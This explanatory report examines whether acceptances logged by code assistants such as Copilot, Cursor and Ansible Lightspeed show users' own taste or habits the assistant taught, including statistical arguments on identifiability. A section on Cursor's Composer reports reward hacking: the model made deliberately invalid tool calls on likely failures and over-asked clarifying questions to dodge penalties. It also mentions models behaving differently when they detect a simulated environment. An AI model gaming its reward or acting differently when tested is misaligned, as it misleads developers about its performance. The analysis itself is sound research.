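# Telling users' own preferences apart from habits taught by an assistant's suggestions

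## What an accepted suggestion records and how users adapt

Inline assistants propose text while a person types. Programmers use them in code editors, and some assistants also write ordinary prose. For example, GitHub, the code-hosting company, has one that continues a programmer's description of a code change. The companies that run these assistants record which proposals people accept, and some train their models to get more proposals accepted. But people adapt to an assistant as they use it. After a few months, someone may accept a proposal because they always liked that kind of code, or because using the assistant has changed their expectations, typing habits, or preferences. It is far from clear whether anyone can use the records to tell these cases apart, or how much it matters.

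### How an inline assistant works

GitHub's *Application card* publicly describes how inline suggestions work in its Copilot assistant. Software collects the code around the cursor, adds context such as snippets from other open files, and sends all of it as a prompt to a large language model (a neural network trained on a great deal of text and code). The model returns a continuation or an edit, which the editor displays so that users can distinguish it from the existing code. The suggestion enters the file only if the user accepts all or part of it, and the user can also dismiss it or ignore it by continuing to type.

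A *suggestion* is text or code that an assistant offers and the user can accept, edit or ignore. An *acceptance* is the logged act of taking a suggestion, usually by pressing the Tab key. An *interaction log* records the suggestions shown and what the user did with each.

CodeCompose, an assistant that Meta built for its own engineers, has a well-documented log of this kind. It dates from 2023 and is primitive by current standards, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that offered one line at a time. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. The software waited for a 20-millisecond pause in typing, sent off the code before and after the cursor, and displayed the reply as grey text, which the engineer could accept by pressing Tab. The log recorded that a suggestion had appeared, whether the engineer accepted or rejected it, and the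 length of any accepted text. The published figures cover 4.5 million suggestions and 16,000 engineers, with an acceptance rate of 22%.

That rate depends on a counting rule. Murali and colleagues counted only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that the engineer had a chance to see and understand them. This sensibly avoids treating a suggestion that flashes past a fast typist as a refusal, but a suggestion can stay on screen that long without being read. Taken literally, the rule also excludes acceptances made in under 750 milliseconds, which is where one would look for reflexive acceptances. In addition, the Tab key also accepted suggestions from the editor's older autocomplete, and engineers complained that the two systems competed. Some logged acceptances may therefore have been meant for the older autocomplete.

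Current logs record more. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's engineers describe the present Copilot system. A suggestion can complete the line at the cursor, rewrite nearby lines or change a distant part of the code. One model response can contain several edits, and the editor shows each one as soon as the user accepts the one before, so a user can go through a whole change by pressing Tab repeatedly. The team counts suggestions shown, accepted, dismissed and ignored, and also how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. The counts of remaining characters help filter out acceptances that users immediately regret.

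Even so, these numbers can change a lot for reasons unrelated to taste. In one of the team's randomised experiments, the model stayed the same and the editor only stopped repeating suggestions that the user had already ignored. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%.

### Preference, expectation and habit

The definition of a preference is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) says the meaning varies by discipline, and many economists have used the word as shorthand for a pattern of choices. By that definition, someone who keeps accepting a kind of suggestion prefers it, which leaves little reason to ask whether the preference is their own. The terms below instead treat a preference as a state of mind that helps cause choices, and they allow that other things can cause the same choices.

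A *prior preference* is what the user would have chosen had this assistant never influenced them. It can differ from what the user chose before the assistant arrived, since people also change for other reasons, such as a new colleague or a book. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, faced the same problem with programs that choose what people see in a feed. They considered using people's initial preferences as the baseline but called the idea very crude. They instead used the "natural" shift, the way preferences would have moved without interference from the system, which they approximated by imagining a recommender that picks items at random. Code has no good equivalent, because people would turn off an assistant that suggested random code. The nearest substitute is probably a comparable group of programmers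 who use no assistant, or who use one with different stylistic leanings.

An *induced preference* is one that a user has because of earlier exposure to the assistant's suggestions. It is still a real preference, and the user may defend it in an argument and act on it when not using the assistant.

A *learned expectation* is a user's belief, formed through use, about when the assistant's suggestions are good enough to accept. For example, a user might find that the assistant gets short checks right and database queries wrong, and accept its suggestions accordingly. This changes their opinion of the tool, but not necessarily their idea of good code.

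An *acceptance habit* is a tendency to accept that no longer depends on judging the suggestion. The term follows its use in cognitive neuroscience, where habits are automatic behaviours that a stimulus triggers without any representation of a current goal (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026, *Does time pressure reveal habits?*). Here the stimulus would be the appearance of grey text.

### The programmer and the early return

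Take a programmer who has to write a function that refunds an order. The function must first check that the order exists and that the customer has paid. For years this programmer has written such checks as nested conditions, one inside another:

```
def refund(order):
    if order is not None:
        if order.paid:
            return send_money(order)
        else:
            return "not paid"
    else:
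        return "no order"
```

A new assistant keeps proposing early returns instead. In that style the function deals with each problem case and exits at once, and the main work comes last:

```
def refund(order):
    if order is None:
        return "no order"
    if not order.paid:
        return "not paid"
    return send_money(order)
```

Nested code and early returns can do the same thing, and programmers argue about which reads better. At first the programmer rejects most of the suggested early returns. Three months later they accept nearly all of them. The example is invented but plausible. GitHub warns in its own card that suggestions may lean towards certain coding styles. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an early study of programmers using the tool, found that they validated suggestions by quick "pattern matching", and several mentioned control structures, the branching shape of the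 code. A quick check of that kind would pick up the difference between nested code and early returns.

A typical entry from the third month might look like this:

```
14:02:31   shown 1,900 ms   58 characters   accepted   58 kept after 5 min
```

At least four stories fit that line.

The style may always have suited the programmer, in which case something other than taste must explain the rise. A previous team's rules may have required nesting, or restructuring the code by hand may have taken more effort than it was worth. Or the early suggestions had the right structure but the wrong details, and the company has since improved the model (Meta had moved CodeCompose to a larger one by the time its paper was accepted). *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) shows one way to look for evidence. It uses logs from an industrial partner to test which features differ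 significantly between accepted and rejected suggestions. If a close match with the programmer's own past code were such a feature, that would support the idea that the style always suited them, provided the past code was written before the assistant arrived, since later code would include any habits the assistant had taught.

Or the programmer may have learned when the tool is reliable. At first every suggestion needed careful review, so accepting one was hardly quicker than typing. By the third month the programmer knows that the assistant seldom gets these checks wrong. They might still slightly prefer nesting but think the difference too small to bother about. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 students before a class on Copilot, straight after it, and again after a ten-day project with the tool.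 On a five-point scale, agreement with a statement that begins "I know what will happen the next time I use GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.59 to 3.58 to 3.83. Overall trust rose only from 2.96 to 3.15, so expectations can change a good deal while general trust barely does. Most of the change in expectations, though, came during the 80-minute class, in which an instructor explained and demonstrated the tool, and the later rise was not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues also chose not to use acceptance rates, because acceptance is a behaviour and trust an attitude, so their figures don't show whether acceptances follow expectations.

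A third explanation is that pressing Tab became a reflex. Programmers often accept a suggestion first and think about it afterwards. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) counted 61 stretches of Copilot use in which programmers put off thinking about a suggestion, in some cases because they wanted to see it with proper code highlighting. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested for something closer to accepting suggestions without judging them. Their assistant occasionally offered 55 students in a first-year course a deliberately unsuitable line, such as one that counts down where the program needs to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions also accepted more of these unsuitable lines, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). Part of that correlation is automatic, since a student who accepts everything also accepts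 every unsuitable line. But students who accepted a lot and still spotted the unsuitable lines would have lowered the correlation, so there can't have been many of them. The task took an hour at most, so the result is good evidence that students accepted suggestions inattentively, but weak evidence of a habit built over months of use.

Alternatively, the programmer's taste may have changed, so that after hundreds of early returns, nesting looks clumsy. *code_transformed* (2025) makes this plausible on a large scale. It found that variable names in public GitHub code were drifting towards the conventions language models favour, such as avoiding single-letter names, and suggested that the models may be influencing human style. The trends were less consistent in C and C++ than in Python. But public code from these years presumably includes many accepted suggestions, so some of the drift could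 be model output that people let through. Only code that people wrote unaided could show that they had come to like the new conventions.

Several of these can be true of the same person. Someone could learn that the tool is reliable, therefore stop checking its suggestions, and also come to like its style.

### What would happen if the assistant changed

The explanations fit the log so far, but they predict different user behavior if we switch the assistant off or have it propose nested conditions instead.

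| Explanation | Assistant switched off | Assistant proposes nested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The style always suited the programmer | Early returns if the old obstacle has gone, nested conditions if it remains | Declines most of them, and would have done so in the first week |
| The programmer learned when the tool is reliable | Back to nested conditions | Accepts them, perhaps after a spell of extra checking |
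| Tab became a reflex | Back to nested conditions, with some stray presses of Tab | Accepts them as before, good or bad |
| The programmer's taste changed | Keeps writing early returns by hand, at least for a while | Declines them, or accepts and then rewrites them |

Neither change helps much to distinguish expectation from reflex, because the programmer keeps accepting suggestions in both cases. Bad suggestions distinguish them better, because a programmer who relies on a learned expectation should slow down where the tool has failed before, unlike one acting on reflex.

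How quickly a user accepts a suggestion might also help separate habit from preference. Rafei and colleagues trained people over six days and 1,440 trials to answer each of four pictures with one of two responses, then reversed the correct response for two of the pictures. With only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, the 28 participants were right 64% of the time on the reversed pictures and 89% on the others. When they had another 0.3 seconds, they gave the old, now wrong responses 19 percentage points less often. By analogy, reflexive acceptances of nested conditions should cluster among the fastest presses of Tab.

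A companion experiment weakens this analogy. In it, 29 people had the same training, but one of the rewards then lost its value and they had to withhold the response that led to it. Slips did not decline when people had more time to respond, and if anything became slightly more common, although a measure that corrected for people's overall tendency to respond did fall a little. Declining a suggestion seems closer to withholding a response than to switching keys, so it isn't safe to assume that a slow acceptance was a considered one.

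Old taste and new taste are the hardest pair to tell apart. In both cases, the programmer rejects nested conditions and may write early returns even with the assistant off. The cases differ in what the programmer would have liked without the assistant, which observing them afterwards can't show. Telling them apart requires evidence from before the exposure, such as which version the programmer picked when shown both in the first week, or a comparison with similar programmers whose assistant tended to suggest other styles.

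Some cases fall awkwardly in between. *Grounded Copilot* reports that suggestions sometimes alerted programmers to corner cases they hadn't considered. Suppose our programmer learned from the suggested early returns to deal with the missing order first, and now likes the style because it prevents mistakes. Under the definition above, this preference is induced because it came from the suggestions, but most people would be glad to have learned it.

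Whether anyone can tell the explanations apart, and with what data, is a separate question from whether it matters which one is true. There are formal reasons to doubt that a log of choices is enough to tell them apart. The difference may matter very little to a company that only wants to predict the next press of Tab, as long as the suggestions stay the same. It matters more once the company trains a model to increase acceptances on the theory that they show what users want. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement measures assign no value to changes in preference, so a system that completely overwrote its users' preferences would still score well if the users stayed engaged. Whether that is a fault in the measures depends on whether a preference the assistant taught deserves less weight than one the programmer already had, which even a perfect method for telling the two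 apart would not settle.

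## How assistants are trained on acceptance

The simplest way to use acceptance records is to train a second, much smaller model to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion, and to hide the ones unlikely to be accepted. The model that makes the suggestions doesn't change. GitHub Copilot seems to have had such a filter by 2022. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the programmer Parth Thakkar found that the software calculated a score from 11 inputs, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. The three authors' best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

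A person's own record is a very good input for such a filter. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, a study of 113 developers at a large technology company, the share of suggestions a developer had accepted over the previous week was among the most important predictors of whether they would accept the next one. The suggestion's similarity to the code just before it made no significant difference. A filter based on past acceptance shows more suggestions to people who have been accepting a lot of them, and it works just as well if they accept out of habit.

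JetBrains, which makes code editors, tested its own filters on live users. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report that accept rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from the assistant fell by 10% to 14%, but with 62 to 151 users in each group, that fall was not statistically significant. The team also has to turn off the old filters to collect training data for new ones, because users can't accept or reject a hidden suggestion. Turning them off fills the gap in the records, but the users supplying the new data have already spent months with the assistant.

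### Cursor's Tab model

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain work on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). The account of Tab, the model behind the editor's inline suggestions, dates from September 2025. Tab ran every time a user typed a character or moved the cursor, which came to more than 400 million requests a day. The team wanted to change Tab so that it stopped producing bad suggestions, instead of filtering them out afterwards.

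They used reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the average reward. Their particular method was a policy gradient. A policy here is the model viewed as a set of probabilities: given the code on the screen, it assigns some probability to each possible suggestion and some to showing nothing. The model picks among these at random, the editor records what the user does, and the training software turns that into a reward. It then adjusts the model's internal weights so that outputs with a positive reward become more likely in similar code, and outputs with a negative reward less likely. In symbols:

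```
∇J = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]
```

R is the reward, J is the average reward, s is the state of the code, a is the suggestion (or silence), and π(a | s) is the probability the model assigns to a in state s. ∇ is the change in the weights that would increase a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many requests. The user's response affects the update only through R, so a considered acceptance and a reflexive one move the weights in exactly the same direction.

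The average must cover only suggestions from the current version of the model. Once the weights change, the existing records are from an old version, so Cursor has to release the new one to users and collect data again. Jackson and colleagues say a full round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, from deploying a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to having the data for the next step. Most companies train on fixed datasets or paid raters and release a new model every few months.

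To explain the reward, they suppose that the model should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

```
0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A model that maximises reward will therefore make suggestions above that threshold and withhold them below it, with no need for a separate predictor. Cursor's actual reward also took account of the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there. The 25% is an illustration, but any reward of this type has some break-even point.

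The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. This is useful because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it also means the training mainly changed how the model decides whether to show a suggestion, which is where habit can do damage.

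### When habit tips the balance

The programmer who likes nested conditions, and whose assistant keeps proposing early returns, might accept, say, 20% of those suggestions on prior preference alone. Over 100 showings, the assistant would earn 15 points from 20 acceptances and lose 20 points from 80 rejections, an average of −0.05 per showing. If the only alternative is to show nothing, training makes the suggestion rarer.

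Now suppose that months of pressing Tab have raised the programmer's acceptance rate by ten percentage points, to 30%. Thirty acceptances add 22.5 points and 70 rejections subtract 17.5, for an average of +0.05 per suggestion. Training now makes the same suggestion more common, even though the programmer's taste in code hasn't changed.

The accept rate would not show whether the model had improved or users had formed a habit. Suppose early returns make up half of the suggestions people see, and people accept 20% of those and 40% of the rest, for an overall rate of 30%. If training removes the early returns, the overall rate rises to 40%. If habit raises acceptance of early returns to 30% and the assistant keeps showing them as often, the overall rate rises to 35%. The second rise does not come from a better model, but a company tracking the accept rate would see an improvement in both cases.

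The harm this does depends partly on how many suggestions are near the cutoff for being shown. Ten extra points change the decision only for suggestions that users would accept 15% to 25% of the time based on taste alone. Less popular suggestions stay hidden, and more popular ones would appear anyway. Average accept rates don't show how many suggestions are in that range. Meta's 22% for CodeCompose, for instance, could come from a mix of suggestions that users almost always accept and ones they almost never do.

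The effect of a habit of accepting suggestions also depends on whether the habit is tied to one style. Suppose the model can offer either version, and the programmer would accept nested conditions 40% of the time and early returns 20%. If a reflex to accept suggestions adds ten points to both rates, they become 50% and 30%, and the model still gets more reward for offering nested conditions. It will interrupt too often, but it will still offer the style the programmer prefers. If three months of early-return suggestions had instead raised only the acceptance rate for early returns, from 20% to 45%, the model would get more reward for offering those, even though the programmer originally preferred nested conditions.

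Some users' habits also affect what others see, because Cursor trained one default model for everybody and p is an average over people who write similar code. If a fifth of them have a habit that raises their acceptance rate by 50 points, p rises by ten points. The other four-fifths, who don't have the habit, then start seeing a suggestion that they accept only 20% of the time.

The ten points may not come from habit. If they come from a learned expectation, each suggestion has become easier to use, and +0.05 may be correct. A change in users' tastes would earn the same reward, whether or not it should count as much. Users' habits hardly change within a two-hour round, so they are effectively fixed during each round of training. Whether a model could also earn reward by changing its users is a separate question.

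### Short suggestions and suggestions that stay

Companies have known for years that acceptance can be a misleading target, mostly because of suggestion length. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) considered treating each acceptance as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion, training a model to predict acceptance, and showing whichever candidate scored highest. They suspected that this would favour fragments. A long suggestion can go wrong in more places than a short one, so the first line of a good answer is more likely to be accepted than the whole answer.

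To test this, Mozannar and colleagues trained a predictor on Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. They then took 164 Python problems with known solutions and had the predictor score every opening stretch of each correct solution, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the complete text. Ideally the complete solution would score highest. But when the prompt already included one to three lines of the solution, the highest-scoring stretch ended within the first fifth of it for more than 60 of the problems, including at least 40 where that stretch was only the first token. With no lines given, the highest-scoring lengths were spread almost evenly. The researchers acknowledge limits to this evidence. The predictor was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short to begin with, and the researchers ranked fragments but did not train a model to write them.

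According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. It also began counting the accepted characters that stay in the file. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then padded its code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

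Mozannar and colleagues interpret an acceptance as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion, which matters for taste as well as length. A programmer who is shown an early return either accepts it or types something, without seeing a nested version beside it. Accepting the early return is therefore weak evidence of which version they prefer, even if habit plays no part.

Much of what determines whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is not in the log. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing at each point, choosing from twelve states. Adding these labels raised a model's accuracy in predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. The programmers added the labels afterwards, when they could see what they had done, so some of the gain may be circular. Still, the gain is large, and a reward based on the log alone counts a distracted programmer's rejection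 against the code.

An obvious remedy is to wait and see what users do with the text after they accept it. Red Hat and IBM did this with Ansible Lightspeed, an assistant for a language used to automate the running of computer systems. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called *strong acceptance*. A suggestion is strongly accepted only if the user accepts it, does not delete it, edits less than half of it, and leaves its critical parts unchanged, such as the name of the module (the command that a step runs).

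Between April 2023 and May 2024, 3,910 returning users received 62,099 suggestions and initially accepted 65.92% of them. They later deleted 18.16% of those they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 6.62%. Under the stricter rule, the strong acceptance rate was only 49.08%. Sahoo and colleagues could not tell why people deleted so much, but they suggest that grey text is hard to review in place, so users accept a suggestion to read it. Others may have been trying out prompts.

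This only partly solves the problem of habit. Suppose the reward is 0.75 if the accepted text survives and −0.25 otherwise, and the programmer keeps every early return they accepted on taste. The suggestion then breaks even when half of the habitual acceptances survive, because 20% plus half of 10% is 25%. In Lightspeed, about 74% of all accepted suggestions passed the strong test. Acceptances made out of habit presumably did worse, but fewer than half would have to survive for the new rule to reverse the outcome.

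Programmers delete code that fails or gets in their way, so checking whether accepted suggestions stay in the code should catch many of the bad ones accepted on reflex. But an early return works as well as a nested condition, so a programmer may keep a suggested one either because rewriting it isn't worth the trouble or because they have come to like early returns.

Lightspeed's records show that strong acceptance did capture some users' preference for short module names. The assistant always wrote these names in full, as the language's style guidance recommends, giving `ansible.builtin.debug` where `debug` would do. Of 1,710 edits to module names, 346 just shortened them, and strong acceptance counted all of these as rejections. But if a user got used to the long names or gave up on fixing them, the unedited suggestions would count as strong acceptances.

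### Training an agent on users' reactions

By March 2026 Cursor had extended its method from Tab to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete whole programming tasks that users describe. There is no grey text to accept, so training has to rely on what users do afterwards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs tests to check that nothing has got much worse, and deploys the result.

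Part of the reward came from Composer's edits. In a randomised comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. These changes are modest, and the faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Both signals have the same weakness as strong acceptance, because a programmer who has adapted to the assistant keeps more of its edits and complains less. Someone who objected to early returns in the first week but has since stopped caring looks like a user the model now serves better.

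Cursor also caught two problems in the training. At first the team discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. This let Composer avoid the penalty it could get for failing a task, so it began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also received no penalty for code it did not write, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some such questions are welcome, but the reward never made it better to stop asking, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

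These are both examples of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. They were fairly easy to recognise because the tool calls broke or the editing stopped. When habit inflates the reward, there may be no visible problem. People accept more, keep more and complain less, so a team watching those numbers has no reason to look for a fault.

### Real users, simulated users and graders

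Cursor still argues for learning from real people. Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training with real users avoids the errors that come from simulating them. Jackson and colleagues add that a model can cheat on a benchmark and get a higher score, whereas real people with work to do will object.

Developers have some independent reason to want realistic training. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano described models that sometimes recognise a fake environment and behave differently in it. However, Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes the next version's main training as large-scale reinforcement learning that closely emulates the real Cursor environment, so data from live users supplements simulation.

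The argument is convincing about how to learn how users will react, because their actual reactions are better data than invented ones. But concluding that the model is getting better for users also requires assuming that their reactions measure how well it serves them. Jackson and colleagues state this condition themselves: climbing the reward gives a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". Real users are a good check on faults that they notice and mind, but not on a style they have stopped noticing or have learned to like.

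A simulated user would have the advantage that its makers could fix its preferences. If they gave it a preference for nested conditions, it would reject early returns just as firmly however often the assistant suggested them. But someone has to decide what that preference is, and if they estimate it from interaction logs, the estimate will include any habits that users in the logs learned from the assistant's suggestions.

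A third option is to have another model judge the suggestions. When GitHub trained its 2025 model for suggesting a programmer's next edit, a large reasoning model assigned the reward using written criteria, including whether the proposed change was easy to read on screen. This kind of grader doesn't develop a habit of accepting suggestions, but it applies the standards of the people who wrote the criteria, even if a user prefers something else, such as nested conditions.

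GitHub returned to users' acceptances at a later stage, when it tested its most promising candidates with real users and looked at acceptance, hiding and speed before deciding what to release. Over the summer of 2025 it tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the existing model. The one that passed, in November, showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, a trade-off similar to Cursor's. Choosing among thirty models partly by acceptance also favors models whose suggestions get accepted, though less strongly than training on every keystroke does. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method in which acceptance is the only check, since it supplies the reward and a higher acceptance rate is also the test for release.

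GitHub was also exploring a version that would adapt to each developer, suggesting code more or less readily depending on which suggestions they accepted, dismissed or ignored. A developer who accepts suggestions out of reflex would presumably get more of them.

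## Why a record of choices alone cannot separate taste from habit

In the study of 113 developers, how much a person had accepted over the past week helped predict whether they would accept the next suggestion. Economists know this kind of pattern from other records. For example, people who were unemployed last year are more likely than others to be unemployed this year. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) describes two ways this pattern can arise.

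Repeated choices can reflect *state dependence*, in which a past choice or experience changes what a person does next by altering their preferences or the prices and constraints they face. An otherwise identical person without that experience would now behave differently. Repeated choices can also reflect *heterogeneity*, in which people differ in lasting ways that the record doesn't measure and their past only hints at. Heckman calls the resulting pattern "spurious" state dependence because the past only appears to affect later behavior.

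The distinction matters for policy. A temporary jobs programme has lasting benefits if being out of work makes people less employable, but the benefits end with the programme if some people were always more likely to lose their jobs. Similarly, if accepting early returns makes programmers accept more of them, an assistant's first few weeks of suggestions can shape what its users accept for years.

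If our programmer always liked early returns, that is heterogeneity. The other three explanations, a learned expectation, an acceptance habit and an induced preference, are all forms of state dependence, because in each case the months with the assistant changed what the programmer does. So even a method that perfectly separated state dependence from heterogeneity could not tell those three apart. Most of the rest of this section explains why even that separation is hard.

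### Heckman's four urns

Heckman uses urns to explain the problem. Suppose each user has an urn of red and black balls and draws one whenever a suggestion appears. They accept the suggestion if the ball is red and reject it if the ball is black.

In Heckman's first scheme, everyone has an urn with the same mix of balls and puts each ball back after drawing it, so past choices don't help predict future ones. In the second, called pure heterogeneity, people still put each ball back, but their urns have different mixes. Someone who has drawn a lot of red probably has a lot of red balls, so past choices predict future ones even though no choice changes an urn. In the third, called state dependence, everyone starts with the same mix, and drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn.

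In the fourth scheme, everyone starts with the same mix, and after each draw some of the balls are swapped at random, whatever colour came up. Past choices still predict future ones, and recent choices predict better than old ones, even though choosing has no effect on the urn. An example is a programmer who comes to prefer early returns because of a new colleague or a change in the team's rules.

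Researchers first studied this problem in accident records, where they wanted to know whether some people are accident-prone or whether one accident makes another more likely. According to Heckman, early attempts used only the number of accidents each person had, and failed. Bates and Neyman showed in 1951 that telling the two apart requires each person's history over time. Interaction logs contain such histories, but these may not be enough to separate taste from habit.

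### Two suggestions, then a third

Consider two invented populations of users, each of whom sees two early returns.

In the first case, people have fixed tastes. Half of them accept any early return with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. In the second case, everyone starts out the same and accepts the first early return with probability 0.5. Accepting it raises the probability of accepting the next one to 0.68, and rejecting it lowers that probability to 0.32.

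The share of users who accept both suggestions is

```
fixed tastes:   0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8  +  0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2  =  0.34
habit:          0.5 × 0.68                           =  0.34
```

and the share who accept the first and reject the second is

```
fixed tastes:   0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2  +  0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8  =  0.16
habit:          0.5 × 0.32                           =  0.16
```

The other two records are also equally common in each population, with 16% of users rejecting and then accepting, and 34% rejecting both. A company with two responses from each of a billion users would therefore have no evidence about which population they came from.

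A third suggestion helps if the habit depends only on the user's last response:

| First two responses | Share of users (both populations) | Accept the third, fixed tastes | Accept the third, habit from last response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | 34% | 76% | 68% |
| Accept, reject | 16% | 50% | 32% |
| Reject, accept | 16% | 50% | 68% |
| Reject, reject | 34% | 24% | 32% |

The difference is clearest in the middle rows. The order of one acceptance and one rejection matters a great deal with this habit, but it doesn't change what we can infer about a person with fixed tastes.

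But a habit can depend on more than the most recent response. Suppose the probability of accepting the third suggestion is 76% after two acceptances, 50% after one acceptance and one rejection, and 24% after two rejections. This is a reasonable habit that grows with each acceptance, and it matches the fixed tastes again. We can do the same at every later step. Whatever acceptance rates a population with fixed tastes would show after each possible history, we can imagine a population of initially identical people whose habits produce exactly those rates.

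Tastes that change for outside reasons, as in Heckman's fourth urn, can also produce the same records as a habit. For example, users might at any moment be in one of two states, accepting every early return or rejecting every one. If half start in each state, and each user has a 32% chance of switching before the next suggestion, whatever they did before, their records match those of the last-response habit exactly, however long the records are. Nobody's taste in code changes that fast, but the kind of function they are working on might, and they may want early returns in only some kinds.

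So the third suggestion rules out only one particular habit or one particular kind of taste. To rule out more, we have to assume something about how long past experience influences habits or how fast tastes drift, and the log doesn't provide that assumption.

### An urn that looks like a fixed taste

Even a long record of choices may not separate a simple, natural habit from tastes that never change, as the Pólya urn model shows.

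Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, describes how the mathematician George Pólya introduced the urn as a model of, among other things, the spread of infectious disease. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each draw, the ball goes back along with another of the same colour. In our terms, each acceptance makes the next acceptance more likely, and each rejection makes the next rejection more likely. After n suggestions, k of which the user accepted, the urn holds k + 1 red balls out of n + 2, so the chance of accepting the next suggestion is

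```
(k + 1) / (n + 2)
```

The probability that a user accepts two suggestions and then rejects one is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. If the rejection comes first, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12 because the denominators are the same and only the order of the numerators changes.

This happens for sequences of any length. The total number of balls grows by one each time, so the denominators are always 2, 3, and so on up to n + 1. The numerators for the k acceptances are 1, 2, up to k, whenever those acceptances occur, and the numerators for the n − k rejections are 1, 2, up to n − k. Multiplying everything together gives

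```
P(sequence) = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!
```

where k! means 1 × 2 × ... × k. The probability of a sequence depends on how many acceptances it contains and not on their order. Probabilists call such sequences *exchangeable*.

Now take a population with no habit at all. Each user has a fixed acceptance rate θ, and these rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user with rate θ produces a particular sequence with k acceptances with probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). Averaging over all users gives

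```
P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dθ = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!
```

This result follows without calculus from n + 1 numbers picked at random between 0 and 1. The first is the user's rate, and each of the others belongs to one suggestion, which the user accepts if its number is below that rate. A user with rate 0.7 then accepts each suggestion with probability 0.7. A particular sequence with k acceptances occurs when the k numbers for the accepted suggestions are all below the user's rate and the other n − k are all above it. The n + 1 numbers can be ranked in (n + 1)! equally likely ways. The k low ones can be in any order among themselves, and so can the n − k high ones, so k! (n − k)! of the rankings fit.

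The two formulas are the same for every sequence of every length, so a population in which each choice changes the next produces the same logs as one in which choices have no effect.

The populations even look alike in the long run. An extra red ball matters a lot when the urn holds three balls and hardly at all when it holds a thousand, so each urn user's acceptance rate eventually settles. Pemantle gives the theorem that the final rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, just like the fixed tastes. After a few thousand suggestions, one person reliably accepts 90% of early returns and another 10%, and each may well describe this as their taste. In the urn population, though, they began with identical urns, and the gap between them came from chance and the lasting effect of the early draws.

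The match also holds when rates are not spread evenly. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) covers the general case, in which the urn can start with any number of balls of each colour. For example, an urn with two red balls and eight black ones matches a population whose fixed rates average 20% and follow a beta distribution, in this case a bell-like curve. *Characterization of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya urn sequences* (2023) states the converse, that choices made at fixed rates always behave like draws from such an urn if the rates follow a beta distribution. Statisticians often use beta distributions to describe how people's rates vary, so finding that such a model fits a log well is not evidence against habit.

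Cane (1977), in *A class of non-identifiable stochastic models*, made a similar point about events that can happen at any time, such as accidents. Under fairly mild conditions, each person's history looks as if they had their own constant accident rate, even if each accident made the next more likely.

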